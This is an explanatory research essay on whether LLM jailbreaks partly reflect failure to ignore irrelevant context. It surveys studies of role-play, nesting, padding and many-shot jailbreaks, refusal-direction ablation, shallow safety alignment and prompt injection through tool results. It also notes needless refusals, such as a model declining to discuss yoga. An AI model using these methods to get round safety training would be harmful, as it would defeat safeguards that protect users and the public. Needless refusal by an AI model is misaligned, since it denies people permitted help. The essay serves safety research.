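# Are jailbreaks partly a failure to ignore irrelevant context?

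## What the question means and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that continue text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers train these models to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse requests for harmful help. The refusals are fairly reliable when a user asks plainly, but much less so when the user rewords the request or adds to it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it refuses in plain form. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 28 jailbreaks on each of 32 harmful requests from developers' own safety tests. For every request, at least one jailbreak worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3.

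Language models also answer questions less accurately when an irrelevant sentence is added, even with no attacker involved. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures this with GSM-IC, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will turn 20 in two years, and the model has to give Jessica's age now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The answer is still 24, but models get problems wrong far more often when they are altered like this.

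In both jailbreaks and errors caused by irrelevant context, text that should not affect a model's response changes it. If these are the same failure, teaching models to ignore irrelevant text should also make them harder to jailbreak, and an easy-to-run arithmetic test might warn of a safety problem. If they only look alike, work on one will not improve the other.

### Three kinds of wrapper, and what counts as irrelevant

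A harmless question, "What is the capital of France?", can illustrate the kinds of jailbreak at issue. The question on its own is the clean prompt. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer in character, for example as a retired sea captain. In nesting, the user places the request inside another task, or a story within a story, for example by asking for a short story in which a pupil puts the question to a teacher and the teacher replies. In padding, the user adds text with no bearing on the request, such as four pages about growing tomatoes before the question. All of these additions are wrappers, meaning text placed around a request, and none of them changes the answer. If the request is harmful, a model that refuses the clean prompt will sometimes comply with the wrapped version.

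Calling all of this "irrelevant context" takes some care. The term here means text in the prompt that should not change the correct response. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, use a narrower definition. They sort context into five classes, with "The capital of Germany is" as the running example:

- golden context contains the answer;
- counterfactual context asserts a wrong answer, such as Munich;
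- related context makes the same kind of statement about something else, such as France;
- irrelevant context is a coherent statement that shares no entity, relation or topic with the question;
- random context is a stray word or string with no meaning in the setting.

On that scheme, the tomatoes would count as irrelevant but the sea captain would not, because the persona is an instruction about how to answer. Even the sentence about Claire's father would not count as irrelevant, since it mentions Claire and Jessica. So the question covers role-play and nesting only under the broad definition, which requires someone to judge that the wrapper should not matter. That judgement is uncontroversial for the tomatoes but harder for fiction. A novelist who wants a tense scene in a laboratory should get a different reply from someone who wants a protocol, but neither reply should contain usable dangerous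 detail.

### How a model gets from a prompt to a refusal

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

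In the attention step the model computes a query vector $q$ for the current token, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ for that token and each one before it. The match between query and key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

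Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the same formula in matrix form. Each layer runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel.

Since the weights add up to 1, any weight that goes to new tokens must come from the old ones. Suppose one important token has a score of 3 and every other token has a score of 0. The important token receives about 67% of the weight among 10 others, but only about 2% among 1,000 others. This drop in a token's share of attention as other tokens are added is called attention dilution, and it is the most obvious way padding could cause both failures. The arithmetic alone doesn't show that it does, because with a score of 10 the same token would keep about 96% of the weight against 1,000 others, and training can produce scores like that.

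The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back, as an introduction in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on the internals of these models, explains. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ when it enters a layer, then

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

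After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, putting "Computers are useful" in front of the Germany prompt lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. If a rival word's logit doesn't change, that cuts the odds of "Berlin" against it to about a third of what they were. A longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3, nearly as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich, which lowered it by 2.6.

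Refusal is also detectable in the residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get the refusal direction, $r$. They removed this direction from every activation in 13 open chat models, using $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and refusals fell sharply. Adding $r$ made models refuse even harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

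The same paper gives an early hint about this question. Arditi and colleagues appended text to 128 harmful instructions given to a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. A random string left the refusal direction strong. An optimised attack string with the same number of tokens suppressed it almost to the level of harmless prompts, and the eight attention heads that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the instruction to the string. The result covers only one attack string on one small model, but token count alone cannot explain the difference because the two strings were equally long.

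Later work has complicated the idea that refusal is a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to "I don't have enough information". They found clearly different directions for them, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, so they acted as a single control. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises other work in which whole families of directions can each control refusal.

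*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) offers the most useful refinement for jailbreaks. It found one direction in models' activations for harmfulness, at the last token of the user's instruction, and a separate one for refusal, at the last token of the whole prompt. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at no. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

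Activation patching is the standard way to test what such internal signals cause. A researcher saves some activations from a run on one prompt and writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one component's activations from the Louvre run makes the model answer "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, that component helps carry the information about which landmark was named. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which the behaviour needs. The two tests can identify different components, and the results hold only for the prompts in the experiment. To compare jailbreaks with distraction by irrelevant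 context, a researcher would find the components that restore a refusal under a wrapper and those that restore a correct sum under an irrelevant sentence, then check how far the two sets overlap.

### One notation for both effects

Let $x$ be a clean prompt, $x + c$ the same prompt with irrelevant text $c$ added, and $w(x)$ the prompt inside a wrapper $w$. Let $A$ be the share of ordinary tasks a model gets right and $R$ the share of harmful requests it refuses. Then

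$$\text{distraction effect} = A(x) - A(x + c)$$

$$\text{jailbreak effect} = R(x) - R(w(x))$$

Both quantities are zero for a model that ignores the added text, and both grow as the added text does more damage. A model's distractibility is the size of its distraction effect. Padding is the special case in which $w(x) = x + c$. It is the cleanest case for comparing the two failures because the same four pages about tomatoes can be used in both formulas.

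The jailbreak effect differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model fulfils under a given jailbreak. Most papers report the success rate. The two can differ widely. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 97% of the clean requests and fulfilled 3%. Under one elaborate combined attack it refused none of them, a jailbreak effect of 0.97, but the attack success rate was still 3%. The model could not follow the prompt, and nearly all its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. This matters for the distraction hypothesis because a confused model may stop refusing without becoming more dangerous.

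The share of harmful outputs without an attack is a baseline to subtract from the attack success rate. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this baseline the harmfulness rate and use "attack success rate" only for prompts under attack. Measured rates also depend on how the outputs are judged. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, and Arditi and colleagues combined a search for stock refusal phrases with a guardrail model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe.

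Comparisons across models need two more precautions. The first is to account for accuracy on the original problems, since a model with lower accuracy there has less to lose. Shi and colleagues therefore also divide accuracy on the altered problems by accuracy on the originals. The second is to avoid comparing average distraction with worst-case jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues have a worst-case measure for distraction, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves it under every irrelevant sentence. Wei and colleagues have one for jailbreaks, which counts a request as broken if any jailbreak works on it.

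### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest version of the idea, the invariance claim, is that jailbreaks and failures to ignore irrelevant context both break the rule that the response to $x$ with irrelevant text should match the response to $x$. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks this way, along with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. Its remedy is consistency training, which trains a model to respond to a prompt wrapped in extra text as it does to the clean prompt. If the wrapper should not matter, the invariance claim is true almost by definition, but it explains little about what causes either failure. A kitchen scale can misread because of a draught or a worn spring. Both errors break the rule that the reading should depend only on the weight, but they need different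 repairs.

The mechanism claim goes further by attributing both failures to the same internal process. One candidate is attention dilution. Another is a set of attention heads that carry unrelated material to the position where the model produces its answer, whether a number or a refusal. The mechanism claim could easily be true of padding and false of role-play, so evidence about one family of jailbreaks should not be treated as evidence about another.

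The trait claim is the strongest. On this view, distractibility is a general property of a model, like poor eyesight in a person, so it should predict which models are easy to jailbreak, and training against either failure should reduce the other. The prediction could hold without the training effect, because careful developers may simply produce models that are good at both arithmetic and refusal, with no shared mechanism. The correlation could also be reversed, with less distractible models being easier to jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted some of Wei and colleagues' attacks only because it could not decode them, while GPT-4 could decode them and sometimes complied. Role-play attacks, however, succeeded more often against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Transfer of training is better evidence for the trait claim than correlation, because it is less likely to occur without a shared mechanism.

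### The rival explanations

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations of jailbreaks, neither of which requires the model to be distracted. One is competing objectives. Developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation. On this account, a persona works because the model treats it as relevant. The content of the text around the request should then matter a great deal, and in their tests it did. An attack that gave instructions about the form of the reply succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-4, and a version with the instructions reversed succeeded on none. The reversed instructions push towards caution, however, so they are not a neutral control. Another attack, which prescribes how the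 reply should begin, allows a better comparison. It succeeded on 22% of requests, against 6% when the prescribed beginning was only a greeting and 3% for requests with no attack added.

Their other account is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, covers far more ground than safety training, so a model can understand some kinds of prompt that it has never learned to refuse. Requests in an unusual encoding are the standard example. Wei and colleagues also put the attack that most resembles distraction in this category. It places the harmful request among unrelated harmless ones, and it cut GPT-4's refusals from 94% to 50%, a jailbreak effect of 0.44, and Claude v1.3's from 100% to 53%. When the prompt contained a single unrelated request and then withdrew it, the effect was only 0.13 for GPT-4 and zero for Claude v1.3.

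Under the same wrapper, both models and GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered a harmless control question correctly. The wrapper weakened refusal without affecting the ability to answer, which fits mismatched generalisation better than distraction. However, one easy question is thin evidence. The attack also folds the harmful request into one of the harmless tasks, so it mixes padding with nesting.

Both accounts are still used. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reworks them in terms of the domains of language that training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence from combined attacks that supports mismatched generalisation.

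Qi and colleagues looked at the response instead of the prompt, and argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model produces. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions. The base version of that model, which has had no safety training, produced harmful output 68.6% of the time, but as little as 2.1% when it was made to begin with a refusal phrase. The two models' token probabilities differed most over the opening tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained models' chance of continuing it rose from near zero to over 50%.

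Safety training does not have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training models in stages made them suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, measured between positions 20 and 100 of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful response goes on, although the signal shows up mainly when researchers insert the marker that opens an assistant's turn.

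Shallow safety training and distraction can both contribute to the same jailbreak. Irrelevant text might keep the first token from starting a refusal, and shallow training would then explain why that one token has such a large effect. But the two explanations imply different remedies and different effects inside the model. If a wrapper works by distraction, the model should take in less of the harmful request and its harm signal should weaken. Zhao and colleagues found that under some jailbreaks the refusal signal fell while the harm signal stayed strong. One explanation is unlikely to cover every family of jailbreak, because *HARC* (2026) found that the pattern depends on the attack. A persona suppressed only the refusal signal, a method that disguises requests as code suppressed both signals, and a method that rewrites requests lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active.

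The predictions below follow from the process in each explanation. "Shared distraction" refers to the mechanism and trait claims together. It leaves out the invariance claim, which is too weak to imply any of these predictions.

| Explanation | Neutral padding | Comparisons across models | Internal recognition of harm | Transfer of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distraction | Lowers refusal and ordinary accuracy together | More distractible models are easier to jailbreak, even at equal general ability | Weakens as the wrapper takes over | Training on distracting text in ordinary tasks strengthens refusal, and the reverse |
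| Competing objectives | Has little effect, because it gives the model nothing to obey | Susceptibility depends on how the model ranks instructions against safety, with no special link to distractibility | Survives, while the refusal signal falls | Little from distraction training; more from training on conflicts between instructions and safety |
| Mismatched generalisation | Lowers refusal if safety training lacked such prompts; ordinary accuracy can hold | Susceptibility depends on the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covered | May fail on unfamiliar forms, even where the model understands the request | Mostly from safety examples in similar formats |
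| Shallow safety training | Has little effect unless it changes the opening tokens of the reply | Susceptibility depends on how deep into a response safety training reaches | Can survive, and can grow during a harmful reply | Little from distraction training; more from practice at refusing partway through a reply |

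## What irrelevant text does to answers and to refusals

If jailbreaks and ordinary distraction share a mechanism, neutral padding should lower accuracy and refusal together. Early evidence on accuracy comes from GSM-IC, an arithmetic benchmark that adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. When Shi and colleagues had code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, solve the problems step by step, it got 95.0% of the originals right and 72.4% of the altered versions. It solved only 6% of the problems every time, whichever irrelevant sentence they added. The 95.0% is slightly inflated because they kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved.

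In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model correctly worked out that she spends $48 a year. With an added sentence about her neighbour buying shampoo every ten months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. Under another prompting method, it took the neighbour's ten months as how long the soap lasted.

Irrelevant sentences on the problem's own topic lowered accuracy the most, to 63.1%, compared with 80.7% for off-topic ones such as a stranger's shoe size. The model could still do the sums, however. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem, the right one was among them 99.7% of the time, and a majority vote raised accuracy to 88.1%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped less, raising accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

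### Longer distractions and newer models

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to seven reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. All seven date from 2025 and are well behind the current frontier. The paper's benchmark, NoisyBench, has 11 datasets covering answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears in four settings: alone, with random documents, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that is related to the question but does not help answer it. Most of the distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens.

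Every model's average score fell in every noisy setting. The drops ranged from 7.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents, to 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues give the range as about 9% to nearly 80%, slightly narrower than their results show.

The way they average exaggerates the large drops. They use the harmonic mean, which for $n$ scores $s_i$ is

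$$\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/s_i}$$

A single score near zero pulls this figure down sharply. The DeepSeek distillation scored 10.2 on one tool-use test without distractors and 0.8 with hard negatives, and that test accounts for most of its drop. With an ordinary mean, the drop is about 45% instead of 80.6% with hard negatives, and about 25% instead of 64.2% with random documents. These losses are still large, but the model is small and was weak to begin with.

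The paper's claim about safety needs a bigger correction. Lee and colleagues write that random distractors are enough to bypass guardrails. They cite falls on BBQ, an alignment dataset that tests social bias with multiple-choice questions, from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But their results table lists both of the lower scores under hard negatives. Gemini scored 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chats, and DeepSeek scored 87.0% and 85.0%. A language model generated the hard negatives for this test under instructions to make each problem harder, so they are not neutral padding.

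Random text sharply lowered some scores. Qwen3-4B fell from 82% to 54% on BBQ with random documents, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 84.7% to 49.5% on a test for signs of a survival instinct. But a wrong choice on a multiple-choice test can reflect lost accuracy as easily as changed values, and none of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Length alone does not explain the losses. When Lee and colleagues sorted distractors by similarity to the question, they found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. When they mixed several kinds of distractor at a constant total length, the mixture did more harm than any single kind. Competition for attention could still explain these results, because text that resembles the question may match the model's queries better and so receive more of the attention weight.

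Lee and colleagues' attention analysis fits that reading. They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic problems with superficially related additions, such as a probability about the animals' weights in a question about a cat and a dog. When the model answered wrongly, it had put far more strong attention on the distracting tokens than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation in one small model, because they did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed. The extra attention might be a result of the model already failing at the problem.

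### Refusals under the same random text

In an appendix to the same paper, Lee and colleagues added random documents or random chats to harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. Two automated methods had already rewritten these requests as jailbreaks. The researchers left out hard negatives because the models that would have written them often refused.

The table compares the refusal rates with the same models' NoisyBench averages. Both are on a scale of 0 to 100.

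| Model | Average, clean | Average, documents | Average, chats | Refusal, jailbreak alone | Refusal, with documents | Refusal, with chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 49.0 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 38.7 | 37.6 | 43.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 82.3 | 75.9 | 79.9 |

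Refusal rates did not consistently fall along with accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose by 11 percentage points with random documents, which Lee and colleagues report as a relative rise of 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 15.5 points with random chats. Only gpt-oss-120b refused less often in both conditions, by 6.4 and 2.4 points. The table has no error bars, so the small changes may be noise.

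Lee and colleagues checked whether the extra refusals came from models refusing everything more often. They used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that tend to trigger needless refusals, and found that refusals stayed level or fell when they added distractors. They suggest that random text makes the subtle signs of a jailbreak stand out more, but they leave testing this to future work.

A simpler possibility, also untested, is that random text distracts the model from the persona or argument in the wrapper and makes it more likely to refuse. A jailbreak works only if the model takes in the wrapper, which is context too. In the notation of the previous section, the experiment compares $R(w(x) + c)$ with $R(w(x))$, while the prediction about neutral padding concerns $R(x + c)$ and $R(x)$, where there is no wrapper to disrupt. So the appendix does not rule out a shared mechanism, but it does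 show that irrelevant text can work against an attacker.

### Padding plain harmful tasks

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) come closer to the right comparison in *When Refusals Fail*. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives a model simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account, and harmful multi-step tasks in areas like fraud and disinformation. The benchmark also includes benign tasks, which show whether the model can still use the tools. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would be due more to the padding than to poor planning.

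They tried four kinds of padding:

- random tokens;
- passages of fiction unrelated to the task;
- encyclopedia and textbook passages on related subjects;
- descriptions of other tasks, both harmful and benign, which the model was supposed to ignore.

The padding came before or after the task description and ran up to 200,000 tokens where the model allowed it. The main results are for random tokens placed after the task, and they differ widely between models.

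| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grows | Performance on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rises from about 5% to about 40% | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Falls from about 80% | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dips slightly, then jumps near the window's limit | Falls by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stays very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried on these tasks |

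It is uncertain how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell because Hadeliya and colleagues give two different figures. In the abstract, they report a drop from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. In the results, they write that the rate halved, which would leave it near 40%. Even the smaller drop would be the largest loss of refusals in the study.

Random tokens are crude padding because they don't look like any ordinary document, and models may treat them as a fault in the input. In the comparison of padding types, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks with unrelated fiction, followed in descending order by related text, random tokens and other task descriptions. That fits the NoisyBench finding that content matters as well as length.

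Padding also hurt GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast more when it came after the task description than before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the model then has to attend across a long gap between the instruction and the work, but they could not check that without access to the models' internals.

There are other reasons for caution about the refusal rates. Three of the four models ran through an intermediary service, and a provider's safety filters may have caused some refusals. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals in very long contexts. Some refusals came after the model had already called one or more tools, so a run scored as a refusal could include a partly completed harmful task. For Grok 4 Fast, the share of these late refusals grew as the padding got longer.

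### Lost competence can look like safety

AgentHarm gives each harmful task a harm score between 0 and 1 for how much of it the model completed. A model can score low because it refuses, or because it tries and fails. As a rough approximation, let $R$ be the refusal rate and $C$ the average share of a task that the model completes when it does not refuse. Then

$$\text{harm score} \approx (1 - R) \times C$$

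Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value at 200,000 tokens, which could be mistaken for an improvement in safety. Its refusals rose from about 5% to about 40%, so the share of tasks it attempted fell to about 0.63 of its original value. Its benign performance halved. If its competence on harmful tasks also halved, the combined effect would reduce its score to about 0.32 of the original, close to the observed drop. On this estimate, lost competence accounts for more of the drop than added refusals do. The estimate ignores partial credit for tasks that the model abandoned midway.

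Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens but did not become useful to an attacker. Its score on harmful tasks dropped severely, and it could not complete benign tasks either, so its refusal rate alone would make it look more dangerous than it was. GPT-3.5 Turbo similarly stopped refusing without becoming useful to an attacker under one of Wei and colleagues' attacks.

The results at moderate padding lengths are more informative because performance was still largely intact. Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, while its performance held up until about 50,000. Between those lengths, its harm score stayed near its level without padding, but it should have risen if padding had only removed refusals.

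DeepSeek-V3.1 completed slightly more of the harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this was because it refused a little less often. This is the study's only sign that neutral padding made a model more harmful in practice.

### Finding harmful sentences among harmless ones

Padding could also weaken refusal at an earlier step, by making the harm harder to notice. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested this in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They took sentences from collections of toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech and mixed them with harmless sentences. They numbered all the sentences and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed while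 adding harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences.

As the number of harmless sentences grew, the model found a smaller share of the harmful ones (recall), and a smaller share of the sentences it picked were harmful (precision). The drop in precision is partly automatic, because each added harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm. The drop in recall is better evidence that irrelevant text interferes with detection, because the number of harmful sentences to find stayed the same.

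The share of sentences the models flagged stayed fairly close to the true share, even as they got worse at picking out the right ones. When they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged too many. Llama-3-8B found 98% of the toxic comments but flagged 37% of all sentences as toxic, when only 11% were. Part of the lower recall in long lists may therefore come from a stricter standard for what to flag.

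This has limited bearing on refusal. To decline a request, a model only needs to recognise that the sentence it has to act on is harmful, and a rough sense that harm is present may be enough, even if the model can't tell which of 200 sentences is harmful. The position effect also differs from the one in the agent study. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that detection was generally best for harmful sentences near the start of the input and worst near the end, whereas the agents did better when the task came after the padding. A single rule about which part of a long prompt models process best would not explain both results.

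### Why many-shot prompts are a different case

Some long prompts lower refusal much more reliably than neutral padding does. In many-shot jailbreaking, the user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a new request. This shouldn't be counted as evidence for distraction, because the model learns from the examples. It does so through in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Users rely on the same ability when they teach a model a date format by showing it three dates.

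The effect grows in a regular way. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces an earlier finding on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: if $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the harmful reply and $n$ is the number of examples, then

$$-\log p \approx C n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Each further example makes the harmful reply more likely, with diminishing effect. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, and its defence is to add one fixed demonstration of safe behaviour.

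Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an account that separates examples from padding neatly. They argue that in-context learning approximates Bayesian updating, in which each piece of evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses. Suppose the model is weighing whether the assistant in this conversation complies with harmful requests or refuses them. If the examples $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent, Bayes' rule gives

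$$\frac{P(\text{comply} \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(\text{refuse} \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid \text{comply})}{P(d_i \mid \text{refuse})}$$

If safety training sets the starting odds at 1,000 to 1 against compliance, and each example is twice as likely under "comply" as under "refuse", ten examples bring the odds to about even. Four pages about growing tomatoes are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they don't change the odds, and neither would more pages. On this account, the examples work because the model treats them as relevant, not because they distract it.

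Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested such examples by mixing harmful ones, in which the assistant answers a harmful request, with benign ones, in which it helps with something innocent, and measuring compliance on 1,404 harmful requests. The two kinds were not interchangeable in any of the four models, so length or general helpfulness alone does not explain the results. At a fixed total number of examples, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more as the harmful share rose. GPT-OSS-20B complied little throughout.

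Dai and Patel then kept the harmful examples fixed and added benign ones, which made the prompts longer. In their fitted model, each doubling of the number of benign examples cut the odds of harmful compliance by about 13% in Gemma-4-31B and 12% in Llama-3.1-8B. Each doubling had no significant effect in OLMo-3.1-32B and raised the odds by about 2% in GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that the reductions occurred because innocent exchanges reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. The benign examples may also have diluted the influence of the harmful ones, just as random documents may have weakened the jailbreaks in NoisyBench.

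The effect of benign examples also depends on training. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, benign examples made it more compliant with harmful requests. After preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour better answers over worse ones, that effect disappeared. Both versions have the same architecture and compute attention in the same way, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to prompt length.

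However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that long stretches of harmless or even meaningless text could also raise compliance in older open models. This happened mostly when an instruction in the prompt already urged the model to comply, and compliance did not rise steadily as the text got longer.

Long conversations mix the two influences. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help after the model first refused. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh level. An automatic classifier rated the user's messages as generally safer over time, while the model's replies kept getting less safe, so the latest message alone cannot explain the decline. By then the context also held earlier harmful requests and partial concessions,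 which can teach a model to comply as many-shot examples do. The study does not establish that accumulated context is the only cause, because a user can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly through messages the classifier rates as safe.

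## Whether the more distractible models are the easier to jailbreak

If the trait claim is right, the models that lose the most accuracy to irrelevant text should also be the easiest to jailbreak. Testing this requires a distraction score and a jailbreak score for each of many models, and no published study appears to have collected both and correlated them. Lee and colleagues have both kinds of score, but for only four models.

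Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, provide the nearest substitute for a direct test. They ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, InjecAgent, hides instructions in the results that a tool returns and checks whether the agent follows them. Resisting these instructions is close to resisting distraction, because the agent has to ignore text that should not change its behaviour. Across 21 models, this resistance had a correlation of +0.21 with safety under jailbreaks, adjusted for general knowledge. The positive sign fits the claim that more distractible models are easier to jailbreak, but chance alone would often produce a correlation of that size (p = 0.35), and the 95% interval runs from −0.36 to +0.67. Hidden instructions also differ from ordinary irrelevant text because they give the model something to obey.

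### Distraction inside the model's own reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, came closer to measuring both traits in the same models. They tested three families of open reasoning models: R1-Distill at 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and s1.1 and EXAONE Deep at 7, 14 and 32 billion.

Yang and colleagues put the irrelevant text in the model's own reasoning. They supplied an unfinished start to the reasoning and let the model continue from there. The inserted text was either empty rambling, reasoning about a different question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the right question, or reasoning about the right question with mistakes in it. They wrote the rambling by hand and collected the other kinds automatically from the reasoning of R1-Distill models. The test covered 2,064 questions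 in mathematics, science and coding.

The larger models were nearly perfect at spotting an irrelevant thought when asked whether it addressed the question. Recovering from the same thought was much harder, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92% in relative terms. When the injected text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Larger models in the other two families also did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, size made little difference.

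Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of them, the model kept reasoning along the lines of the irrelevant thought. It paused to reconsider at least once in 29, but only rechecked steps within the wrong problem. Telling the models to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

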